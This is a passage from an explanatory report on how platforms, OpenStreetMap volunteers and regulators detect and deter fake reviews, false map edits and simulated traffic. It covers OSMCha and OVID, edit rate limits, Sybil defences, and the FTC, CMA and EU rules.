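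The program never reads the text, so even perfectly written reviews would not change these scores. It would miss a campaign that uses each account only once, and the researchers exclude such campaigns from their claims. Behavioural methods are also weak on new products. *Detecting Fake Reviewer Groups in Dynamic Networks* (2026) warns that groups organised in private chats can quickly dominate a product's first reviews. At that stage the product has few links in any graph and no usual rating pattern for comparison.

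### What the platforms disclose

The large platforms describe their detection systems only in outline. Google names the kinds of signal its software checks and sometimes gives an example. Gupta reports that in 2022 Google's software detected a sudden rise in business listings with websites ending in .design or .top. Analysts confirmed that the sites were fake, and Google removed them and disabled the accounts. Google has not published its thresholds or its models' error rates.

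Trustpilot describes its software in similarly general terms. Amazon says it has more than 12,000 employees who look for fraud, according to RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews*, but that number doesn't show how well they find it. Yelp discloses more than the others in one respect, because a link at the bottom of a business's page lets anyone read the reviews that its software does not recommend. This is why researchers have been able to study Yelp's filter, and why so many have used it as a source of labels.

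Companies have a reasonable argument for secrecy, since a broker who knew that ten reviews in a day set off an alarm would post nine. The argument is weaker for some methods. The guarantee that Hooi and colleagues give for FRAUDAR, for example, holds even if fraudsters know the whole graph and exactly how the method works. Publishing error rates would also help a broker much less than publishing thresholds.

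Outsiders lack the platforms' private data, so they cannot check whether two accounts shared a phone or whether a deleted review was fake. Overgoor and colleagues argue that regulators and journalists could still use public data to monitor recruited reviewers. Their method works best on Amazon, where recruits openly review many products, and it can't measure how many fakes the platform removed before anyone else saw them.

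An outsider can also buy fake reviews and count how many survive, as Which? did with its invented company. But a single order from one broker is far too small a sample to estimate the share of fake reviews a platform catches.

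## How are false map edits detected and undone?

OpenStreetMap publishes every edit with the name of the account that made it, so anyone can look for patterns that Google and Yelp mostly keep private. Speed is a harder problem, because edits go live before anyone has checked them and a detector can only shorten the time that false data stays on the map. Much of the project's effort since 2023 has therefore gone into limiting how much damage a new account can do before somebody notices.

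### Rules that flag suspicious edits

*Towards Automatic Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* (Pascal Neis, Marcus Goetz and Alexander Zipf, 2012) describes an early detector, OSMPatrol. It scores each edit by fixed rules based on things like the mapper's reputation, the type of object and how many of the tags are established. The rules make it easy to see why the program flagged an edit, but somebody has to choose every rule and threshold.

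Scoring edits one at a time leads to many false alarms on changesets that contain many edits. If a program wrongly flags 5% of honest edits, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one edit in an honest changeset of ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Researchers who later tested OSMPatrol counted a changeset as vandalism if the program flagged any edit in it. On test sets where about half of the changesets were vandalism, OSMPatrol caught 94% of the vandalism, but only 53% of the changesets it flagged were vandalism.

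OSMCha, a viewer that many volunteers use to look through recent edits, applies its rules to whole changesets. It flags a changeset as a "mass deletion" if it deletes more than 1,000 objects and as a "possible import" if more than 70% of its edits create new objects. It flags mappers with fewer than five edits or fewer than five days of mapping as "new mapper". Other rules flag comments with words such as "google" or "pokemon", or mappers whom moderators have blocked several times. A volunteer still has to look at each flagged edit and decide whether to undo it.

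The flags give volunteers far more edits to check than there are cases of vandalism. Seto's 2026 study, *Spatiotemporal Analysis of OpenStreetMap Editing Activities in Japan Using the OSMCha*, collected all 740,038 changesets made in Japan from 2022 to 2025. OSMCha had flagged about a third of them. In 2025 it flagged about 68,000 changesets in Japan alone, or 186 a day.

Most flagged changesets are probably harmless. The most common flag only means that the mapper is new, and another means that the mapper asked for a review. After an earthquake on the Noto Peninsula in January 2024, volunteers rushed to map the damaged area, and more than 7,000 changesets got the new-mapper flag. OSMCha flagged only 4% of changesets from StreetComplete, a phone app for adding small details on site.

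The flagged share fell from 40.7% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025, which Seto attributes mainly to changes in the rules. Two rules, one about invalid tags and the other about the shapes of major roads, produced about 22,000 flags in 2023 and none in 2025. Meanwhile, flags for suspicious words and for previously blocked mappers became much more common. The flagged share is therefore a poor measure of vandalism, even for comparing one year with the next.

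### Checking business entries

Search-marketing spam needs different checks because the business is often real. *Removing spam from OpenStreetMap* (Allison P, 2025) describes one American mapper's approach. If someone has placed a business on top of a road, or renamed the road after the business, the mapper reverts the edit immediately. If the entry is in the right place, the mapper corrects the address and telephone number, checks the website and deletes any advertising copy.

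The last check is whether the business physically exists. Some firms use a virtual address, where a service receives post for companies that have no premises there. If every unit in a building has its own street number, a listing with a unit number is a warning sign.

Most of these checks catch people who don't know how OpenStreetMap works. A fake locksmith listing with every field filled in correctly would pass nearly all of them, and only the last would be hard to pass. Allison P finds spam mainly by watching for new entries with a description, because genuine places rarely need one, and has considered using a language model to look for generic comments and advertising copy.

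### A detector trained on past vandalism

Researchers can also use volunteers' reverts to identify edits that other people considered vandalism. *Attention-Based Vandalism Detection in OpenStreetMap* describes OVID, a neural network trained on such edits.

The researchers searched the map's history from 2014 to 2019 for reverts whose comments mentioned vandalism. If the comment named the offending changeset, they used that changeset. Otherwise, they used a case only if the revert deleted an object that a single user had worked on, since they could then be fairly sure whose edits were at fault. This produced just over 9,000 cases, and they added the same number of ordinary changesets chosen at random. The paper's introduction puts the number of vandalism cases at over 18,000, but according to its data section, 18,276 is the total for both kinds. The dataset leaves out any vandalism that nobody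 noticed.

OVID uses three kinds of information. The first describes the changeset: how many objects it creates, changes and deletes, how large an area it covers, which editing program the mapper used and how long the comment is. The second describes the user, including the age of the account, the number of active weeks and the number of past edits. The third describes each edit, such as whether it changes a name, how many people have worked on the object before and how long ago it was last changed.

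The model then has to combine the edits, of which there may be one or many. A simple average would hide one renamed square among twenty new benches. OVID uses attention, a method that gives each edit a weight according to how relevant it seems. The user and changeset information forms a list of numbers called the query, Q. Each edit also becomes a list of numbers, which serves as both its key, K, and its value, V. The model computes

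attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where QKᵀ measures how well the query matches each edit, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1.

In a changeset with three edits, for example, the scaled match score might be 4 for a renamed square and 1 for each of two new benches. Softmax raises e (about 2.72) to each score, giving 54.6, 2.7 and 2.7, and divides each result by the total. The renamed square gets a weight of 0.91, and each bench gets 0.045. OVID does this several times in parallel with different learned settings, so one set of weights might concentrate on names and another on deletions. Further layers combine the result with the user and changeset information to produce a score between 0 and 1, and OVID classifies changesets that score above 0.5 as vandalism.

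OVID skips this step for changesets above a fixed number of edits (the researchers tried 10, 20 and 30) and uses only the information about the user and the changeset, because a single edit matters little in a huge import. The attention mechanism would therefore not have helped judge the scripted uploads of October 2023, some of which changed 10,000 objects at once.

### How good are OVID's scores?

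The researchers tested OVID on changesets from users it had not seen in training, and on a smaller collection of about 1,000 incidents that volunteers had identified by hand in 2018. About half the changesets in each test set were vandalism. The table also includes the score a detector would get by flagging everything.

| Detector | F1, cases from reverts | F1, cases found by hand | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
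| OVID | 81.7% | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| OSMPatrol | 69.2% | 66.6% | 67.9% |
| Neural network using descriptions of the edits | 77.0% | 31.7% | 54.3% |
| Flagging everything | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

OVID's average is 8.14 points above that of OSMPatrol, the best earlier method by this measure, but OSMPatrol was barely better than flagging everything. On each of the two test sets, OVID beat the best rival by 4 or 5 points. Its main advantage was that it did reasonably well on both.

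On the cases from reverts, OVID had 80% precision and 83% recall, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 20% of ordinary changesets. If 1% of changesets on the live map were vandalism, only about 4% of its flags would be correct. The researchers suggest that a stricter setting, which had 97% precision and 20% recall in the test, could block edits automatically. At 1% vandalism, about three-quarters of that setting's flags would still be wrong, but it could be useful for choosing which edits volunteers check first.

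Information about the user mattered most. Without it, precision fell from 80% to 67%. New mappers have little history, so a detector like this tends to flag their edits as suspicious.

The researchers assumed that vandals do not try to evade detection, which was reasonable for data from 2014 to 2019, when OpenStreetMap had no automatic detector to evade. They argue that faking a user history would take a lot of effort because it means maintaining an account for a long time. But a vandal can avoid that effort by taking over an established mapper's account, as seems to have happened at least once.

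OSMCha has since moved in a similar direction, and more of its flags now come from mappers' records and comments. The measures OpenStreetMap adopted after the 2023 attacks were much cruder than OVID and were mostly meant to slow vandals down.

### Reverting thousands of edits

A revert script finds the last good version in each damaged object's history and uploads its data as a new version. Undoing one vandal's edit can restore another's, as happened in June 2024, so the person running the script needs a list of all the accounts involved. If an honest mapper has since added a speed limit to a renamed street, the script has to keep that change while restoring the name, or leave the street for a person to fix.

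If a vandal has deleted a street and its nodes, the script must restore the nodes before the street, and the street before any bus route that includes it.

In the October 2023 attack, one new account uploaded 99 changesets in under three hours, according to zstadler (2023) in *Limit number of edits per user and day*. These affected 216,722 nodes, 426 ways and 288 relations, about 20 objects a second, and the account changed many of them more than once. In a comment on *Add the ability to rate limit edits*, zstadler (2023) reported spending more than three weeks reverting the vandalism in Israel and sorting out well-meant attempts to redraw the damaged areas.

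### The cap on new accounts

OpenStreetMap's main defence is a rate limit, which caps the number of changes an account can upload in an hour. The developer tomhughes (2023) proposed it in *Add the ability to rate limit edits* in late October, and the project adopted it on 15 November. New accounts start at 1,000 changes an hour, and the cap reaches 100,000 after a week. If other users report an account, its cap falls, but by default never below 100. Moderators and accounts approved for bulk imports have separate limits.

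Mappers have disagreed about how long the initial cap lasts. A contributor to the forum thread *The new rate limiting prevents participants to Missing Maps mapathons from saving* wrote that it covers only the first hour after the first upload, while HeiGIT describes it as a limit for the first day. The description of the code shows that HeiGIT is nearly right. The cap rises with the square of the time since the user started editing, and 1,000 is the minimum. If t is the number of hours since then, and a week is 168 hours,

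hourly cap = 100,000 × (t / 168)², or 1,000 if that is higher.

The formula gives a value above 1,000 after about 17 hours, close to the 18 that tomhughes gives, so the 1,000 is an hourly cap for most of the first day.

| Time since first edit | Changes allowed per hour |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,000 |
| 1 day | about 2,000 |
| 2 days | about 8,200 |
| 4 days | about 32,700 |
| 7 days | 100,000 |

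A log in the forum thread also contradicts the claim that the cap lasts an hour. A beginner at a mapping event in February 2024 started uploading at 17:01. The last four changesets, opened between 18:09 and 18:45, contain exactly 1,000 changes in total (89, 10, 311 and 590), so the cap was apparently still in effect in the second hour. These are the original settings, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Rate limiting* article warns that the calculation may change without notice.

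The cap would have limited the account that zstadler described to 3,000 changes in three hours, instead of more than 217,000. But it applies to each account separately. In the 2023 waves, vandals deleted names from more than 400,000 objects. A single account would need almost three days to do that under the cap, even with its growing allowance, and volunteers would probably block it on the first day. At 1,000 changes an hour each, 400 accounts could do it in an hour, and moderators blocked about 6,500 accounts that August. The cap therefore does little unless the project also makes it hard to create accounts in bulk.

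### Beginners caught by the cap

The cap counts every node, way and relation, so adding one building uses several changes. A square building takes five, four for its nodes and one for the way that joins them, so a beginner can add 200 in an hour. A round hut drawn with 30 nodes takes 31 changes, so a beginner can add only 32 in an hour.

Many beginners draw huts like these at mapathons, which are group mapping events such as those run by Missing Maps. Participants often create an account at the event and map for only an hour or two. Soon after the project introduced the cap, an organiser from Médecins Sans Frontières reported that it had affected at least five of the charity's mapathons in South Korea, Czechia and Spain. The organisers, who train the beginners and check much of their work, asked the project to double or triple the cap.

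A member of the Data Working Group replied in the discussion of the code that beginners who map very fast often map badly, and that the group usually advises them to slow down. The member pointed to a building that a beginner had drawn as a perfect circle with 30 nodes, although the satellite picture suggested something closer to a hexagon. Another mapper answered that the houses in that area probably were round.

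Harel M (2023) defended the cap in *Limit number of edits per user and day*, reporting that the vandalism and slow repairs had made veteran Israeli mappers question whether to continue. Harel M argued that keeping them mattered more than accommodating newcomers. A mapathon supporter objected that the project should not have to choose between the two groups.

HeiGIT analysed edits from January to October 2023, before the cap existed, and found that it would have affected 3,304 new users, about 2.5% of the total. At least 1,904 of them were taking part in humanitarian mapping, and the Data Working Group had blocked only 294. So the cap would mostly have stopped people acting in good faith.

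Counting changesets gives the opposite impression. Of the 58,193 changesets the cap would have affected, 39,978 came from 134 accounts that were later deleted. Most of these changesets were probably vandalism, since vandals often delete their accounts. Humanitarian mappers made only 9,462. The cap is therefore quite good at stopping vandalism, though it does not distinguish vandals from other mappers very well.

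HeiGIT suggested raising the cap to 2,000 or 2,500. A cap of 2,000 would have affected only 312 of the humanitarian mappers and still stopped most of the changesets from deleted accounts. A critic on the forum calculated that a cap of 2,500 would have let through about 12,000 more changesets by vandals, assuming that every affected account later blocked or deleted belonged to a vandal. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much volunteers can clean up. One mapper in the code discussion thought that reverting 20,000 changes was easy but reverting two million was not, which supports a somewhat higher cap.

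The cap harms beginners partly because they learn about it only when the server refuses their upload, after they have done the work. Raifer (2023), in *Report rate limit settings in capabilities API call*, proposed that editing programs count changes and warn mappers as they approach the limit. The cap can also damage the map. In August 2025, a mapper with a new account tried to upload about 1,100 changes in two parts, according to a later comment on *Add the ability to rate limit edits*. The first 1,000 apparently went through and the rest did not, which left the buildings scrambled.

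That incident suggests the project had not raised the cap by then. An answer in the forum thread *What is the rate limit for new accounts?* also gives the starting limit as 1,000 and advises new mappers to upload smaller batches more often. Mapathon organisers can ask the Data Working Group to exempt accounts that need to upload a lot, but this is less practical when many participants have only just registered.

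### Making accounts harder to create

The accounts used in the August 2023 attack were easy to create because somebody had written a script to automate a sign-up process designed for people. According to a member of the Data Working Group in *How about limit new accounts?*, a technical change slowed sign-up and made the vandal do more of it by hand. The project also limited how many changeset comments a new account could post, to stop the floods of messages. It is hard to tell how much these restrictions, rather than the cap on edits, helped end the waves.

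Contributors to the forum could not agree on how strict the defenses should be. Some wanted a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs, and others firmly opposed it. One suggested closing registration for two weeks so that the vandal would get bored. Others pointed to Wikipedia, which has filters that automatically reject certain edits, bots that revert vandalism as soon as they detect it, and blocks on internet addresses that hide a user's location. Some of these would be hard for OpenStreetMap to copy because its volunteers would have to write the software and agree on rules for using it.

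In late January 2026, OpenStreetMap took a step similar to Wikipedia's and temporarily blocked new registrations through Tor, after sustained abuse by one malicious actor, according to the newsletter weeklyOSM (2026). Tor is a network that passes internet traffic through several computers to hide where it comes from. Blocking it denies vandals a free way to disguise repeated registrations, but it also affects people who need anonymity, such as a mapper in a country where drawing a border the wrong way is a crime.

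Around the same time, the Data Working Group was dealing with a set of linked accounts that had harassed people, added false data and used AI-generated images as "proof". Snijder, a member of the group, described them in a notice blocking another account suspected of being connected. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that AI can be used to fabricate support for false edits, which was unnecessary for the scripts of 2023. Volunteers who question an edit often ask the mapper for a source, and a photograph may no longer be enough to confirm the edit.

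The project is also working on restrictions for particular places. HeiGIT found that Ukraine had by far the most changesets that the cap would have affected, so a stricter limit there could allow a looser one elsewhere. The update *Notification preferences, Summer conferences, and upcoming changes to trace uploads* describes initial support for "Moderation Zones", areas that moderators can mark as sensitive. The developers had not yet switched the feature on, and planned to use it first to block anonymous notes (comments pinned to the map) rather than edits.

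### How Google screens suggested edits

Google checks suggested edits before publishing them, so nobody has to revert the false ones its software catches. It uses a Gemini model to look for suspicious changes of category. A fixed rule that flagged every change of category would also catch many honest ones, such as when a bar starts serving food and becomes a restaurant. A language model can judge that this is much more plausible than a café becoming a plumber.

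Gemini seems to have contributed little at first. If the "thousands" of edits it blocked in the first part of 2025 meant 9,000, that was about one in 8,800 of the 79 million blocked that year, and Google's other systems must have stopped nearly all the rest. Gemini has presumably done more since then.

Google has not published what share of correct edits the model rejects. Plausibility is also a poor guide when something unusual has happened. For example, the correct report of the collapsed bridge in Hickory could easily have looked like vandalism.

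### Traffic from cars that do not exist

Navigation apps also rely on data that users don't deliberately submit. Waze, which Google owns, estimates traffic from the speed and position of phones running the app. Gang Wang and colleagues showed in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2016) that software could pose as one of these phones and report the movements of a nonexistent car. One simulated vehicle could make Waze show a false traffic jam and reroute real drivers. Large numbers of simulated vehicles could also track real users, because the app showed the positions of nearby drivers.

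Wang's team proposed a defence based on physical encounters, since a limit on edits would not help against simulated cars that each send about as much data as a real one. When two phones are close enough to exchange short-range radio signals, they create a signed record of the meeting. Over time, these records link phones into a large network. An attacker can invent any number of meetings between simulated cars, but these cars have no radio and cannot meet a real phone unless the attacker takes an actual device out on the road.

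The operator then starts with some phones it trusts and spreads trust along the links. As a simplified example, suppose each link to the real network carries one unit of trust. An attacker with 20 real encounters gets 20 units to share among all the simulated cars. With 1,000 simulated cars, each gets 0.02 units on average, and adding more cars makes each share smaller. An ordinary phone that has met 50 others can receive up to 50 units.

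This resembles the graph methods for finding fake reviewers, except that a simulated car can't pass a real one on the motorway, while a fake account can review a popular restaurant as camouflage without going there. The defence worked well in large simulations, but these may not capture some problems a real service would face. A driver in a remote area, or with a new phone, has few encounters and might look simulated. The operator would also learn which phones had been near each other, which many drivers would reasonably dislike.

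In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled 99 phones through Berlin in a handcart, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. Records of encounters between phones might not have stopped this, because the phones were real and close to one another and to passers-by. In *Sybil-Based Attacks on Google Maps or How to Forge the Image of City Life* (2022), Cihan Eryonucu and Panos Papadimitratos used simulated devices to manipulate what Google Maps showed about traffic and how busy places were.

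The radio part of Wang's proposal has become more realistic. During the Covid-19 pandemic, phones in many countries recorded encounters over Bluetooth to warn people who had been near someone infected. But Apple and Google's system kept these records on the phones to protect privacy, and Wang's defence needs a central server that can see the whole network. Neither Google nor Waze has announced such a defence.

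## What do verification, warnings and the law add to detection?

A detector has to judge whether a contribution is honest after someone submits it. Platforms can also ask for proof of purchase or identity beforehand, warn readers about a business, or temporarily stop accepting reviews. Governments can punish businesses that cheat. These measures make cheating riskier or more expensive, but there is little evidence of how much cheating they prevent.

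### Proof of purchase

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label shows that somebody bought the product there, but not that the buyer used it or bore the cost. Shoppers whom agents recruit on Facebook get their money back through PayPal, outside Amazon's payment system.

The best evidence that verification helps comes from a study of American hotels by Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier, published in 2014. They compared reviews of the same hotels on Tripadvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only people who had booked through the site could. Independent hotels with small owners, which have the most to gain from fakes, had relatively more five-star reviews on Tripadvisor, and their neighbours had relatively more bad ones there. A hotel's real faults would hurt its ratings on both sites, so the difference probably reflects fakes that the booking requirement kept off Expedia.

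Amazon's label is less reassuring. Overgoor and colleagues found signs of coordinated recruitment behind about one in eight verified five-star reviews in 2023, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews. Assuming 80% of five-star reviews had the label, nearly half of those without it would show these signs. So a verified review is better evidence than an unverified one, but a fake can easily have the label.

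A verified buyer's rating can still mislead if the site asks for it too early. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged the review platform Sitejabber with inflating its clients' average ratings and review counts. According to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform With Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, Sitejabber had collected ratings at checkout from real customers who had not yet received their orders.

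Google Maps would lose most of its reviews if it required proof of purchase. Most parks don't sell tickets, and a café has no record of who its cash customers were. A phone's location could show that a reviewer had been nearby, but software can fake a location, and Google would have to store a record of people's visits. On OpenStreetMap, a mapper who corrects a street name has no purchase to verify. The nearest substitute is a photograph of the sign, which AI can now fabricate.

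### Proof of identity

After the Lambency case, Sgcarmart considered confirming reviewers' phone numbers by text message. This takes an honest reviewer a minute, but it is only a small obstacle for a broker with plenty of SIM cards. Passport checks would be much harder to get round because one person could no longer pose as 19 customers. A broker could still pay 19 real people, though, which is more or less how Reputifly worked.

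Identity checks would reduce honest reviewers' privacy. Someone who wants to review a fertility clinic or a landlord has good reason not to hand over a passport. From 2007 South Korea required large websites to check the identity of people who posted comments, but the share of malicious comments fell by less than one percentage point, according to official figures. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean services. The country's Constitutional Court struck down the requirement the following year. The rule covered comments rather than reviews, but a review site that kept copies of passports would also risk having them stolen.

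Checks also discourage occasional reviewers, which could make ratings easier to manipulate. By the formula in the first section, a business with 40 reviews averaging 3.8 needs 29 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.3. If an identity check had put off half of its honest reviewers, the business would have 20 reviews and, with the same average, need only 15 fakes. The check would have to make each fake about twice as hard to get just to offset this.

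### Notices and pauses

Google puts a notice on a business's profile after removing suspected fake reviews from it. It can also block new reviews for a time and hide the existing ones. Readers seem to respond to such warnings, as *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* found. In experiments published in 2020, Uttara Ananthakrishnan, Beibei Li and Michael Smith found that people trusted a review site more when it displayed fake reviews and marked them as fake than when it quietly deleted them.

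A public notice about fake reviews is fair only if the business bought them. Platforms can rarely see who paid, and a business could buy five-star reviews for a competitor to trigger a warning. This objection, which He and colleagues raised against banning sellers, also applies to public notices.

Google also pauses new reviews of a place after a sudden spike, which limits the damage from an attack much as OpenStreetMap's cap on new accounts does. Eleven one-star reviews would lower the average of a restaurant with 40 five-star reviews to 4.1, but if Google paused reviews after the fifth, it would fall only to 4.6. The pause also blocks reviews from honest customers, including those who come because the restaurant was on television that week. And it would do little about a broker like Reputifly, whose reviews went up at intervals.

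In *Fake and misleading reviews* (March 2026), the CMA also tells British shoppers to be wary of reviews that seem too slick. This advice is doubtful because a chatbot can copy real reviewers' spelling mistakes, as one did in Meng and colleagues' experiment. The CMA's suggestion to read three- and four-star reviews is sounder, since brokers mostly sell five-star reviews and attackers post one-star ones. Short educational messages can also help, as one did in Akesson and colleagues' shopping experiment.

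### The American rule

The FTC unanimously approved a rule on fake reviews in August 2024, by five votes, and it took effect that October. Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026) lists six banned practices, including writing, buying or selling reviews that materially misrepresent who the reviewer is or what they experienced; paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative; and using threats to suppress criticism. The ban on misleading reviews covers AI-generated ones, but an honest customer can still use a chatbot to tidy up the wording. The rule also treats a star rating without text as a review.

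The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, 100 fakes could in theory cost a business $5.3 million. To win a penalty, the FTC has to show that the business knew, or should have known, that its conduct was illegal.

This may be why the FTC began with warnings. On 22 December 2025 it sent letters to ten companies, which it did not name. Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule* calls this the FTC's first public enforcement action under the rule. The letters followed consumer complaints and information the companies had submitted, according to KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026). One practice the letters mention is paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family.

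In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which claimed its supplements would make children taller. Employees had allegedly written reviews of products they had not used, including one that described a growth spurt of twelve inches in six months. According to Advertising Law Updates' *It's a Tall Tale*, fake social media profiles also posted software-generated comments on the company's pages. TruHeight and its two principals must pay $750,000 to settle these charges and those about its health claims, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Bars TruHeight Growth Claims, Imposes $750,000 Payment* (2026).

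### Fifteen thousand repair firms

The second case involves both fake reviews and fake business listings. In May 2026 the US government and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, a company near Chicago, and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The company allegedly created more than 15,000 fictitious profiles of local electricians, plumbers and similar businesses on Google Search and Maps, according to Olshan's *DOJ and Illinois AG Target Alleged “Fake Local” Lead Generation Scheme*.

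The addresses in the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) include a doughnut shop in Texas for an electrician and the fountain in the town square of Woodstock, Illinois, for a heating firm. Callers reached mostly overseas staff, who sold them a visit or a membership. The company then looked for someone to do the work, and in many cases nobody turned up. The complaint alleges that since at least 2018 the scheme has deceived well over 100,000 people and taken tens of millions of dollars. No court had tested these allegations when the government filed them.

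Bernath, his family and others allegedly posted five-star reviews to dilute the one-star reviews from real customers. Two reviews of an invented electrician, posted under the names "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis", used photographs of a North Carolina professor and a former executive in Virginia. Neither name was in the company's customer database.

That database shows what the law can add to detection. Google could compare accounts, dates and devices, but it had no list of the company's customers to check the reviewers against. Singapore's regulator also got evidence the platforms didn't have by contacting Lambency's customers and questioning Reputifly's director.

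Legal action is slow, though. The complaint includes a Google search from October 2025 that still returned one of the invented electricians, more than seven years after the scheme allegedly began. Cases of this size also make little difference to the total, since 15,000 profiles are about 0.1% of the 13 million fake listings that Google removed in 2025.

The earlier formula for when cheating pays gives a rough estimate of how often the FTC would have to catch cheaters to deter them. Suppose a restaurant gains $25,000 a year from an extra half a star. If getting caught cost as much as TruHeight's $750,000, cheating would stop paying once the chance of getting caught exceeded 25,000 / 775,000, or about 3%. By May 2026, a year and a half after the rule took effect, the FTC had sent ten letters and brought two cases under it, so the chance for an ordinary restaurant must be far below 3%.

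### The Rytr order

Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, had a tool for generating testimonials and reviews. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving subscribers the means to deceive, and said some had generated tens of thousands of reviews. That December, Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any such service. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, two Republican commissioners dissented. One, Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the commission, objected to treating a tool as illegal because of how somebody might use it.

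The FTC set the order aside on 22 December 2025, the same day as the warning letters to the ten companies. It said the facts alleged did not amount to a violation and the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Only two commissioners were voting by then, and both agreed. According to CFO Dive, the commission argued that nobody had accused Rytr itself of creating fake reviews.

The original commission had a reasonable concern, since it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to need tens of thousands of reviews. But its order also banned using the tool to draft truthful reviews. Neither decision is likely to have changed the supply of fake reviews much, because any general chatbot can write them.

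### The British ban

Since April 2025, British law has banned submitting or commissioning fake reviews, hiding that someone paid for a review, and publishing reviews in a misleading way. Unlike the American rule, it also requires sites that publish reviews to take "such reasonable and proportionate steps as are necessary" to prevent and remove banned reviews, according to the Act as quoted in RPC's *CMA launches 5 x investigations into fake and misleading review practices* (2026). HSF Kramer says this means publishing a policy, regularly assessing risks, and setting up processes to find fakes, remove them and stop them from reappearing. A site that does too little can be liable for fakes that other people post.

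The CMA can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, without going to court. It gave businesses three months to adapt, then checked the websites of more than 100. ICPEN's *CMA action on fake reviews* (2025) reports that 54 might be failing to comply, mostly because their policies on fake or paid reviews were missing, unclear or hard to find. The CMA wrote to all 54, and 90% made changes.

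In March 2026 the CMA opened investigations into five businesses:

| Business | What the CMA is investigating |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car sales site | Whether it left out one-star reviews, which also kept them out of its star ratings |
| Feefo, a review company | Its part in this, as Autotrader's moderator |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
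| Just Eat, a food delivery app | Whether its rating system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' scores |
| Pasta Evangelists, a food company | Whether it offered undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews |

Most of these cases concern conduct that a fake-review detector would miss. For example, a detector can't find honest reviews that a site never published. None of the cases is about a broker or a network of fake accounts.

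The CMA has not reached a conclusion in any of the five review cases. It had promised an update in September 2026, but in mid-October Cochrane (2026) wrote in *Direct consumer enforcement* that all five were continuing and that news would come "in the coming months". By then the CMA had settled seven of the eight pricing cases it opened in November 2025. It has no legal deadline for the review cases, according to A&O Shearman's *CMA targets fake online reviews in expanding consumer enforcement programme*.

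The CMA had already obtained formal promises, called undertakings, from the two largest companies it had investigated under the older law. In January 2025 Google agreed to put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught using fake reviews, to stop them from receiving new reviews, and to remove all reviews from repeat offenders' profiles for a time. It also agreed to ban people who repeatedly post fake reviews of British businesses, wherever they live. In June 2025 Amazon agreed to act against fake reviews and against sellers who move the good reviews of one product onto another.

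### The European rules

Since May 2022, EU law has required a business that shows customer reviews to say whether and how it makes sure that they come from people who bought or used the product. The business may not claim that reviews are from real customers unless it has taken reasonable steps to check, and it may not submit or commission false ones. The EU duty is weaker than the British one, because a site that admits to checking nothing has met the disclosure requirement.

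Shortly before these rules took effect, the European Commission and national authorities examined 223 large websites. They could not confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure their reviews were authentic.

The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms generally, protects reviewers too. A platform that removes a review must usually give the reviewer its reasons and a way to appeal. Small companies are exempt from some of these obligations.

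### Should platforms be responsible?

The case for holding platforms responsible is mainly practical. Google can see which accounts share a phone, but a plumber who gets a fake one-star review can see only the reviewer's name and rating. A platform can also act on millions of reviews at once. Gandhi and colleagues' work suggests that some platforms would profit from leaving believable fakes up. US law mostly does not hold platforms responsible. The FTC's rule does not make a site liable merely for hosting other people's reviews, and federal law generally protects platforms from claims about what their users post.

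A platform that risks a fine for every fake it misses may remove too much honest criticism. The detector in the first section caught 80% of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 5% of 9,000 honest reviews. If the site, worried about fines, lowered the threshold until the detector caught 90% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest reviews, it would remove another 100 fakes and 450 honest reviews.

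British law guards against this to some extent, because suppressing genuine negative reviews can also break it. But an inspector can spot a fake review on the page much more easily than notice that an honest one is missing. The pressure to remove reviews can be strong in Germany, where businesses often challenge bad ones as defamatory, and Google now shows on their profiles how many it has taken down after such complaints.

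The strongest reason to regulate platforms is that the people selling fake reviews may be abroad. A British regulator can do little to a broker in another country who sells reviews through Telegram. It can fine the British businesses that buy them, much as Singapore's regulator obtained undertakings from Reputifly's clients, but first it has to identify those businesses. On Amazon the buyer of the reviews may be abroad too, which leaves the platform as the only party the regulator can easily act against. Premium Home Service was easier to sue because its owner was in Illinois, even though most of its call handlers were not.

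Small sites have reason to worry about cost. Cripps' *Fake reviews* (2026) says that what the CMA expects depends on a site's size and risk, so a small wedding directory wouldn't be expected to build a graph neural network. But the maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a site with a turnover of £500,000 could in principle be fined 60% of its annual income. Hiring a moderation company doesn't remove the risk, because the site remains responsible. If these costs persuade small sites to drop reviews, more reviews will end up on Google.

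All of these rules are about commerce. The Premium Home Service case shows that they can apply to false business listings, but they do little to help a project like OpenStreetMap when someone who isn't selling anything makes a false edit, such as moving a street to another continent.

### Has any of this reduced the number of fakes?

Nobody seems to have shown that a warning, a review pause or a law has reduced the number of fake reviews on a whole site. The hotel study is the best evidence for any measure in this section, but it compares two sites instead of following one before and after a change.

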